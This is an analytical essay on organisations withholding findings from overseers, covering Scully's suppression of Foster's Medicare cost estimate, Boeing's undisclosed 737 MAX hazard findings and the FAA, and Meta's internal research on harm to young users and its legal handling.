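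In September, at the request of 18 senators, GAO considered the narrower question of whether Scully's actions fell under a ban in federal spending law. Every year since the 1998 budget, Congress had barred the use of federal money to pay the salary of any official who prevents, or threatens to prevent, another employee from communicating with Congress about their agency's work. The rule began with the Postal Service, where the postmaster general had told staff in 1971 that the service must speak to Congress "with only one voice", arguing that nobody could control answers coming from some 30,000 post offices. GAO relied on the inspector general's facts and found that Scully's actions fell "squarely" within the ban.

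GAO also answered the constitutional objections. Nobody had asked Foster for classified information, and his estimates weren't part of the administration's private deliberations, since the White House had published its Medicare plan in March 2003, before the requests began. GAO accepted that an agency may choose who speaks for it, make employees report their contacts with Congress and ask for a liaison officer to join the conversation. An employee doesn't have to reply to a member, but a superior may not stop one who is willing to. GAO thought the requests to Foster for data and technical help were different from a request for the administration's policy.

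GAO has the stronger argument, because its reading leaves the president plenty of control and still gives the 1912 right some meaning. But GAO could only recommend that the department recover Scully's pay since the first prohibition, about half of his $145,600 annual salary. The department refused, and a spokesman said "we fundamentally disagree", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Former Medicare Chief Should Repay Salary, Office Says*. Scully said GAO had never interviewed him and that the matter was "not up to GAO anyway". Executive branch officials follow the Justice Department's legal opinions when these conflict with GAO's.

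Practice still changed. Before Foster testified in March 2004, and before any of the three opinions was issued, Thompson told him he was free to answer members of Congress. When he retired, Foster told Carey that the inspector general's and GAO's investigations had reminded politicians of Congress's right to technical information, and that every later administrator had accepted his office's independence. In 2011 the office of Senator Grassley, a Republican, cited GAO's decision in a letter to the federal firearms agency.

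Whistleblower law fit Foster's case poorly. It protects federal employees who report lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or danger to the public, and an honest forecast of a bill's cost is none of these. The 1912 right of federal employees to give Congress information has no such test, but it doesn't cover even government contractors, and staff at private AI companies depend on separate laws.

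### What the benefit cost

The drug benefit began in 2006, so the ten-year estimates include only eight years of it. For the drug provisions alone, Foster's office had forecast $510 billion and CBO $409 billion.

For a while, the higher estimate seemed more likely to be right. Holtz-Eakin (2005) reported in February that CBO's projection had barely changed since 2003, but within weeks CBO added $70 billion to its forecast of Medicare spending for 2006 to 2015, mainly because of the drug benefit (Commonwealth Fund, 2005). Hunter, of the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, predicted in *How the Drug Entitlement Drives Different Medicare Cost Estimates* that the benefit would probably cost far more than many estimates at the time.

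The drug benefit cost less than either office had estimated. Foster explained why to Carey when he retired in early 2013. His office had assumed that growth in drug spending, then 12 to 15 per cent a year, would slow, but it slowed much faster than he had expected. Insurers charged patients far less for generic drugs than for branded ones, and the generic share of prescriptions rose from around 40 per cent to over 75 per cent. This shift was the biggest surprise, whereas the two offices had disagreed mostly about how many people would enrol. CBO's estimate, though also too high, was the closer of the two.

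### A wrong estimate that Congress should still have seen

Scully's defenders could argue from this that he did the country a favour. If Foster's estimate had come out, Congress might have rejected the benefit because of a forecast that proved too high, even though the benefit ended up costing less than promised. That would have been a loss to the people who came to use it.

But nobody knew in 2003 which forecast would prove better, and Scully doesn't seem to have been judging their quality. GAO found no sign that he objected to Foster's methods or doubted the results. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, Foster told an actuaries' conference in 2011 that Scully "didn't try to change our analysis" and only chose which results to release. An official who releases forecasts based on their usefulness will sometimes withhold good ones as well as poor ones, and the legislators voting can't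 tell which he has withheld.

The withheld figure was also informative despite being too high. Two competent offices had used much the same data and reached totals 35 per cent apart, which showed how uncertain the cost was. In 2004 Bill Thomas, the committee's Republican chairman, said it was probably most accurate to treat the two estimates as a range, "since neither one is going to be correct". Members would have been better able to do that before the vote if they had been given both figures.

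DeLay objected that Congress must use CBO's numbers, which made the actuary's "irrelevant". The budget rules determine which figure counts towards a spending limit, but members can still read another estimate and ask why it is higher, or decide, as Johnson did, that it is wrong.

An estimate's accuracy does affect how an agency should release it. If Scully had thought the enrolment assumptions were unrealistic, he could have sent the figure with a note saying so and attached CBO's reasoning. If Foster's staff had found an arithmetical error, a few days' delay to fix it would have been reasonable. Since no complete estimate of the final bill existed until 23 December, the honest answer in November was a range of $500 billion to $600 billion for earlier versions, with a warning that the cost of the last changes had not yet been estimated.

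## Boeing's 737 MAX: hazard findings that missed the regulator and the board

Staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, didn't know that some of Boeing's findings about the 737 MAX airliner existed, so they couldn't ask for them the way congressional staff kept asking for Foster's estimate. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

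The fullest account of what Boeing knew beforehand is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records and help from whistleblowers. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Some of its judgements go further than the documents it quotes.

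### What the software did

In 2011, facing competition from a new, fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to update the 737, a 1960s design, with larger engines. The low wings left too little room for them, so engineers mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled. When the nose was already steeply raised, engine thrust could raise it further and cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also went slack where FAA rules require a smooth change in force.

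Boeing's answer was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When sensors near the nose measured too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots, most of whom had never heard of it.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. Boeing had built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and acted only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

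On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The captain didn't mention this step in the maintenance log. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, again after a false sensor reading, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

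### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airliners seldom meet. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

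A few hours later Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, emailed an official in the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, the office that decides how much training pilots need. Forkner asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, saying it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. According to the House committee, the officials who approved the request learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew of it when he sent the email.

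Other parts of the FAA had heard more. Boeing told the committee that it had informed the agency "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. But an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the change was missing from the certification plans and from a preliminary safety assessment. The panel concluded that information about MCAS had gone in fragments to groups that weren't in contact with each other. The training office, which had the most immediate decision to make, was working from the old description.

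At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. Boeing's lawyers replied in 2020 that employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and called it "new". The committee accepted that Boeing hadn't hidden the system's existence. But Boeing had diluted the disclosure by pairing the name with a description that gave the FAA little reason to look closer. The transportation department's inspector general found that MCAS was consequently "not an area of emphasis" in the FAA's review.

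Boeing also stood to lose money if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. In that case, it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, which it thought would take about two hours.

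### The ten-second finding

In 2012 Boeing used a flight simulator to study what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will deal with a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. One Boeing test pilot, helped by good teamwork, took about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and rated the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for a failure expected to kill several people.

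The engineer who reported the test asked two colleagues whether to rate the failure as hazardous or "step up to catastrophic" on the assumption that some pilots would be slow to respond. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should not be able to cause a catastrophe, so the higher rating would have made it hard to justify relying on one sensor.

Boeing chose the lower rating, which assumed "pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork". Pilots do train for a runaway stabiliser, but Boeing later removed MCAS from their manual. Unlike an ordinary runaway, a faulty sensor also sets off several other warnings at once. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included those warnings.

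Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and June 2018, a year after the aircraft entered service. At least four employees authorised to act for the FAA wrote, reviewed, approved or received them. The committee found no sign that any of the four told the agency. Boeing found no record of sharing the documents and said no rule required it to. Leverkuhn told the committee's staff that he hadn't known of the finding. Teal learned of it while preparing for his interview in 2020. When he approved the redesign, he also didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

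This fits a failure to escalate better than suppression. The committee listed the finding under a "culture of concealment" and called Boeing's silence "inconceivable and inexcusable", but the records it quotes contain no order to hide the result, and the two heads of the programme didn't know about it. The finding was also narrow, based on one pilot's slow response in one type of manoeuvre more than three years before the redesign.

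Even so, it would have given FAA engineers a reason to ask how many airline pilots might be equally slow and what the stronger version of MCAS would do to them. Boeing could not have answered the second question, because it did not repeat its failure analyses after March 2016.

### The chief technical pilot's messages

In November 2016, eight months after writing to the FAA, Forkner exchanged instant messages with a colleague about a 737 MAX simulator he was testing. He wrote that MCAS was active at low speed and behaving wildly, and that he had therefore unknowingly lied to regulators. The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, since nobody had told them.

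Neither pilot corrected the record with the Aircraft Evaluation Group. In January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to delete MCAS from a second document, the table of differences between the old and new models that guides pilot training. The FAA certified the aircraft in March.

Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department months before it sent them to the FAA in October 2019, when they became public. It then passed on an explanation from Forkner's lawyer, who said Forkner had been complaining about a faulty simulator.

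Prosecutors took the messages as evidence of deceit. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group. Later that year prosecutors charged one person, Forkner, with fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of every charge it considered.

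Forkner's acquittal on fraud charges leaves open why the training office never received a correction. Boeing was relying on him to describe MCAS to that office. Teal and Leverkuhn, the two managers who approved the redesign, both told the House committee that somebody should have informed Forkner's team of it, but neither was certain that anyone had.

### Employees who act for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives judge on the FAA's behalf whether designs meet its rules. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. It at first kept responsibility for two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but handed final approval of both to Boeing in the last months before certification.

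Delegated certification can put a single employee in the same conflict as the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. One Boeing employee representing the regulator agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS to outsiders. In December 2015 another asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The same engineer raised concerns again in June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him. Participants in a meeting that month decided that no redesign was needed to deal with a faulty sensor.

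Boeing says that its experts and pilots considered the problem and judged that crews could manage it with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". They overruled the concern, though they may have been sincere. But the representative didn't take the concern to the FAA, so the agency had no chance to reach a different view. No rule specifically required the representative to report it.

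The evidence against Boeing is stronger on a cockpit alert that warns pilots when the two sensors disagree. In August 2017 Boeing realised the alert did not work on most of the aircraft, eventually more than 80 per cent of the fleet. An authorised representative consented to a plan to fix it in 2020. Boeing told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the Lion Air crash, and in August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working. The FAA's acting head said safety rules didn't require the alert, but that every aircraft needed a working one once it was part of the approved design.

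In 2016 Boeing conducted an internal survey of its representatives, which a whistleblower later gave to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA opened a formal action against Boeing over such pressure in November 2018. The problem seems to have lasted. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reported that in September 2025 the agency proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with safety officials' independence.

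In December 2018 the FAA's own staff estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths, if MCAS was never fixed. The estimate was not a forecast for the following few months. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, but pilots and airlines didn't have the estimate when they decided whether to fly. A year later Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he wasn't familiar with its details.

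### What reached the directors

After the crashes, shareholders of Boeing, a Delaware company, sued its directors in Delaware on the company's behalf. They relied on the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 case, which requires directors to set up information systems and respond to red flags. To establish liability, shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor judgement. *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, repeats a common description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory" in corporate law.

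The claim had become somewhat easier to bring in 2019, when Delaware's supreme court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Food safety was "mission critical" for such a company, and the board had no system for monitoring it.

In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, applied the same reasoning to aircraft in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular time set aside to discuss it. Executives had no standing instruction to report safety problems to the directors, and employees had no channel for doing so. Management chose what to tell the board, and most of it concerned the business.

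The court also faulted the directors for ignoring red flags between the Lion Air accident and the second crash, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021).

These conclusions come from a ruling on the directors' request to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge accepts the shareholders' detailed allegations as true, as Kramer Levin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Caremark Claim to Proceed Against Boeing Directors* explains. The shareholders had Boeing's internal board records, and where those records contained nothing in the directors' favour, the judge thought it reasonable to infer that nothing existed. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) stresses this point to companies. A board that discusses safety without recording it therefore takes a legal risk.

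The judge dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Sixteen months later, a court ruled that McDonald's officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The claims against Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million before trial, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

Regular safety reports might not have brought the ten-second finding to the board, because the two managers running the programme didn't know about it. Before October 2018 a safety committee would probably have heard that certification had gone well. After the Lion Air crash, the obvious question for directors to ask the engineers was what Boeing's own tests had shown about pilots' reactions to MCAS, and the answer was in six documents. Boeing's board set up a permanent safety committee in 2019. Boards outside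 manufacturing also depend on executives for information. In 2023 OpenAI's directors said that their chief executive had not been consistently candid with them.

The Boeing ruling hasn't made such suits easy to win. By August 2026 the same court had dismissed another shareholder case, over the manufacturing problems that led an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX to lose a door plug in flight in January 2024, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

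### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, and agreed at the same time to suspend the prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and to improve its compliance with anti-fraud laws. The prosecutors blamed the two technical pilots and said that senior management had not taken part.

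The door plug came off two days before the three-year agreement expired. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department offered to drop the charge if Boeing paid a $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and spent $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. Prosecutors argued that a jury might otherwise acquit the company.

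O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He said the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but the law gave him no power to refuse the dismissal on that ground. On 31 March 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). In May the court refused the families' request for a rehearing because it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal, Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

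Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, described the litigation in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In 2022 O'Connor ruled that the department had broken the law by negotiating the first agreement without consulting the families. The appeals court called their challenge premature in 2023 and, in Cassell's account, too late in 2026. Boeing's lawyer told the court that the company "deeply regrets" the crashes and that more than 60 other families had supported the 2025 agreement.

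In the same litigation, O'Connor accepted the families' argument that if Boeing had been open with the FAA, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. This is the closest thing to an official answer on whether disclosure would have saved lives. The argument is plausible because a Lion Air crew survived the same fault the day before the first crash, once someone told them which switches to use. It is less certain for the Ethiopian flight, whose pilots had the bulletin Boeing issued after the first accident, although it didn't mention MCAS by name.

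### The 2020 certification law

The FAA reviewed the certification of MCAS after the Lion Air crash. According to a draft that the House committee read, the agency found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no violation of FAA rules. The committee concluded that the rules should require disclosure, and Congress added that requirement in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act.

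Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about a new airliner without being asked, including how any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command works and how it can fail. MCAS is such a system, so Boeing would now have to disclose both the 2.5-degree figure and its assumptions about pilots' reactions. The act also gives the FAA a say in who serves as an authorised representative, forbids managers to interfere with these representatives, protects their direct contact with the agency, and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

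The act also set up an expert panel to examine how companies like Boeing use their delegated powers. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised how its representatives were supervised, leaving managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But managers could still retaliate against the representatives through decisions about pay and about whom to send home first in a downturn.

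## Meta's research on harm to young users

Social media apps are not subject to disclosure rules like those for new airliners, and no US agency approves them before release. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021, could therefore study its young users and keep the results private. Former employees and lawsuits have made some of those results public.

### The Instagram surveys

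Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Wall Street Journal. Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) described the Instagram research in the Journal article *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*.

Company researchers ran focus groups, diary studies and online surveys in 2019 and 2020. A slide from 2019 read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to a March 2020 presentation, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent of British users and 6 per cent of American users traced the wish to kill themselves to Instagram.

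Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021). She wrote that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body image problems, and that some of the research relied on just 40 teenagers. The surveys asked about 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. On all of them except body image, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

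Raychoudhury was right about the one-in-three figure, and the 2019 slide was badly worded. Her point about the other 11 problems is weaker, because comfort for lonely girls doesn't cancel harm to girls who dislike their bodies. Both sides also relied on teenagers' opinions about how Instagram had affected them. Such answers can indicate a problem, but establishing how the same teenagers would have felt without the app takes an experiment.

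### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a project called Mercury, which measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to Time magazine, they planned to have a random sample stay off for a month. In early tests, people who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

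The public learned of this in November 2025 from the *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court brief by school districts suing Meta and other platforms. The districts had obtained Meta's documents through the lawsuit. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reported their claim that Meta called off further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the study's result. One employee insisted that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another, quoted by Firstpost, asked whether leaving bad results unpublished would make Meta look like tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

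These quotations come from a brief by an opponent of Meta, who had every reason to choose the most damaging ones. According to Fast Company, Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company was disappointed that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". People who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to. This is a serious objection to a one-week test that relies on people's own reports, because participants know they have quit.

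Researchers can partly design around this objection. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported an experiment on about 35,000 users before the 2020 US election. They paid some people to stay off an app for six weeks and a comparison group to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone experienced quitting. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. These effects are small but in the same direction as Mercury's.

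Meta staff co-authored the papers with outside academics, who by agreement had the final say over them. So Meta did let an unwelcome finding of this kind become public when it had given up control of publication in advance. It kept control of Mercury and, according to the districts, stopped the work when it could have improved the design.

### The virtual reality studies

Meta also sells virtual reality headsets and offers social worlds where strangers meet and talk. In September 2025 four current and former employees gave Congress documents about research on children in these worlds. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. They complained that lawyers and managers had prevented researchers from recording findings in the first place.

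TechCrunch's *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim* (2025) describes Sattizahn's main example, an interview in Germany. A teenager told the researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his ten-year-old brother in Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world. Sattizahn said his manager made him delete the recording.

Meta responded that privacy law requires a company to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It called the allegations a few examples stitched together to fit a false story. It also said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division.

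The privacy argument could justify deleting the recording, but it doesn't explain why researchers could not keep an anonymous note that a family had reported adults propositioning a child. One interview can't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to run a survey.

### How legal review changes a study

According to TechCrunch, Meta changed its policy on research into sensitive topics, including children, about six weeks after the Haugen disclosures. It advised researchers that they could limit the risk of such work by involving lawyers, because legal privilege would protect their communications from "adverse parties". It also advised them that they could report findings more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal" and "not compliant".

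A lawyer who joins a project early can influence what researchers ask. The whistleblowers said Meta discouraged staff from studying how children under 13 used its virtual reality apps. A possible motive is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, whose duties apply to a service not aimed at children once its operator has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. A study that finds ten-year-olds on such a service can therefore create new legal duties for the company.

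Lawyers can also change the wording of research. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued by Judge Yvonne Williams in October 2025, describes four sets of messages that Meta researchers wrote to each other between November 2022 and July 2023. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. In the third, they discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenage mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation to Meta's executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Lawyers had also advised on that presentation.

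The executives had the power to act on that presentation. Editing it to limit liability could weaken the finding inside the company as well as in any later lawsuit, so the executives might never learn what the researchers thought the evidence showed.

Finally, staff label the exchange as privileged, and the company withholds it if someone sues. The label alone doesn't make it privileged, because a court has to look at the purpose of the communication. But a company with thousands of documents can apply the label widely and leave its opponents to challenge each one. In September 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Meta to review 300 such claims again, according to *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* (Atkins, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers had cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege.

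Much of this advice is ordinary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, points out that lawyers often stop an employee from presenting a guess as the company's conclusion. A researcher who writes "this is negligence" on a slide is giving a legal opinion without legal training. The same editing becomes harmful when it removes an accurate finding.

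### When a court can lift privilege

Attorney-client privilege exists so that clients can speak frankly and lawyers can talk them out of breaking the law. Under the *crime-fraud exception*, a client loses it by using a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. In the District of Columbia, whoever wants the documents must show probable cause to believe that the client sought a lawyer's help for that purpose and misused the advice. Probable cause means reasonable grounds, well short of proof. Courts there also apply the exception to other misconduct that undermines the legal system.

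The District had sued Meta in 2023 for misleading consumers. Meta handed over the four documents, then took them back as privileged after the District drew attention to them. Williams read them in private and rejected two of the District's three arguments, including a claim that Meta had waived privilege by publicly denying that it hid research. She accepted the third, finding probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to "obfuscate its potential liability". She based this on Meta's lawyers having advised changes to research to limit liability while a large group of federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, which had begun by October 2022, was under way. She said she was not deciding whether Meta had actually sought and followed such advice.

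Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Williams refused to reconsider and told the company it could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages, as Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*.

Two California courts reviewed the same documents in January 2026 and left Meta's attorney-client privilege in place. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, sets out the federal court's reasoning. Advice to destroy evidence would have lost its protection, but Meta still had the versions from before and after the lawyers' comments. It had already produced seven versions of one study, MYST, and the disputed wording in that study's proposal was ultimately unchanged,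 although the slides did change. The court ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions so that the plaintiffs could compare them, and warned that its ruling depended on those versions existing. The Los Angeles court held that a lawyer may advise confidentially on the direction of research, and on whether to publish it, so long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

Meta then asked the District's appeals court to step in, and in July 2026 the court declined. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the test of whether the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams's conclusion. That test is hard to meet, so the decision left her order standing without endorsing all of its reasoning.

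California's approach is more predictable than the District's, and it works well for a plaintiff who wants to know what a report said before a lawyer saw it. It doesn't help when a lawyer persuaded researchers not to ask a question, because no earlier version exists. The District's approach comes closer to addressing that problem, but, as the Chamber objected, "obfuscate" could describe much normal legal caution.

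In August 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, considered whether Sattizahn could testify that lawyers had pushed him to alter findings, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She said a lawyer's comments on research in progress are mostly business advice, so privilege doesn't protect them. Even where privilege does apply, she suggested, a researcher could still describe what a report contained before a lawyer had it changed. She declined to bar his testimony outright, but doubted that virtual reality research was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram.

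### What Meta told Congress

In March 2021 a member of the House asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about social media and children's mental health. He said that the research he had seen found that connecting with people through social apps "can have positive mental-health benefits". Some research, including some of Meta's own, had found this, but he did not mention the slides on body image.

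In August 2021 two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, asked Mark Zuckerberg for the company's internal research on harm to young users. Wells and colleagues reported that the company replied with a six-page letter that did not include the studies and said it kept them confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff. The legal protection for internal debate covers federal agencies, not companies. Nobody outside the company had a clear claim to the Instagram surveys before the senators asked, but Meta's refusal was suppression, even though the two senators could not compel an answer. After the Wall Street Journal's articles, the company published two of the slide decks with notes criticizing their wording, and its head of safety told a Senate hearing that the research was not causal.

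The dispute over Project Mercury is harder to settle. A Senate committee asked Meta in writing whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. According to Time's account of the brief, Meta answered only "No." The school districts say that Meta "lied to Congress". TechSpot likewise reported that Meta's claim to have no definitive evidence of harm to teenage girls conflicted with its own research.

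If Mercury was a valid study, Meta's "No" plainly conflicts with it, because the study tested a change in use and found a change in both symptoms. If Meta sincerely thought expectations had spoiled the result, it could say that it still didn't know. The finding as quoted is also about people who stopped using Facebook, and doesn't single out teenage girls. But even on Meta's reading, the bare "No" was misleading, because a fair answer would have mentioned an experiment that pointed towards harm and explained why the company distrusted it.

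Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, denied in an October 2021 interview that the company would commission research and then "deliberately brush it under the carpet" because it disliked the implications. If the school districts' account of Mercury is right, his denial was false. Meta says it dropped the study because it was flawed.

### Two verdicts and a settlement

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have concentrated on how Meta designed its apps and what it said about them. This makes internal research especially important, because a company's own findings can be strong evidence that its public statements were misleading.

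In New Mexico, the state argued that Meta had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation and harm to children's mental health. On 24 March 2026, after a trial that examined a large volume of internal correspondence, the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The penalty was $375 million, while the state had sought more than $2 billion. *Landmark Verdicts Could Unleash New Legal Playbook Over Social Media Harms* (Lima-Strong, 2026) explains that jurors imposed the maximum of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations. In August a judge added over $500 million and ordered changes to the apps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness* (2026).

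A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who had used both from a young age. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors thought the companies knew of possible harm to minors and failed to warn adequately. They awarded $6 million, and Meta's 70 per cent share is $4.2 million. Meta is appealing both verdicts. It says it is open about the difficulty of removing harmful content, and that no one can link teenagers' mental health to a single app.

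The largest case, brought by 29 states, began in federal court in Oakland on 18 August. In the California Attorney General's office's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026), Kentucky's attorney general said that Meta had "concealed what it knew". National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* reports testimony by Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, that internal research found young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta disclosed. It also reports that the states confronted the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, over his public promotion of "Take a Break", a feature that 1.8 per cent of teenagers used, according to an internal document.

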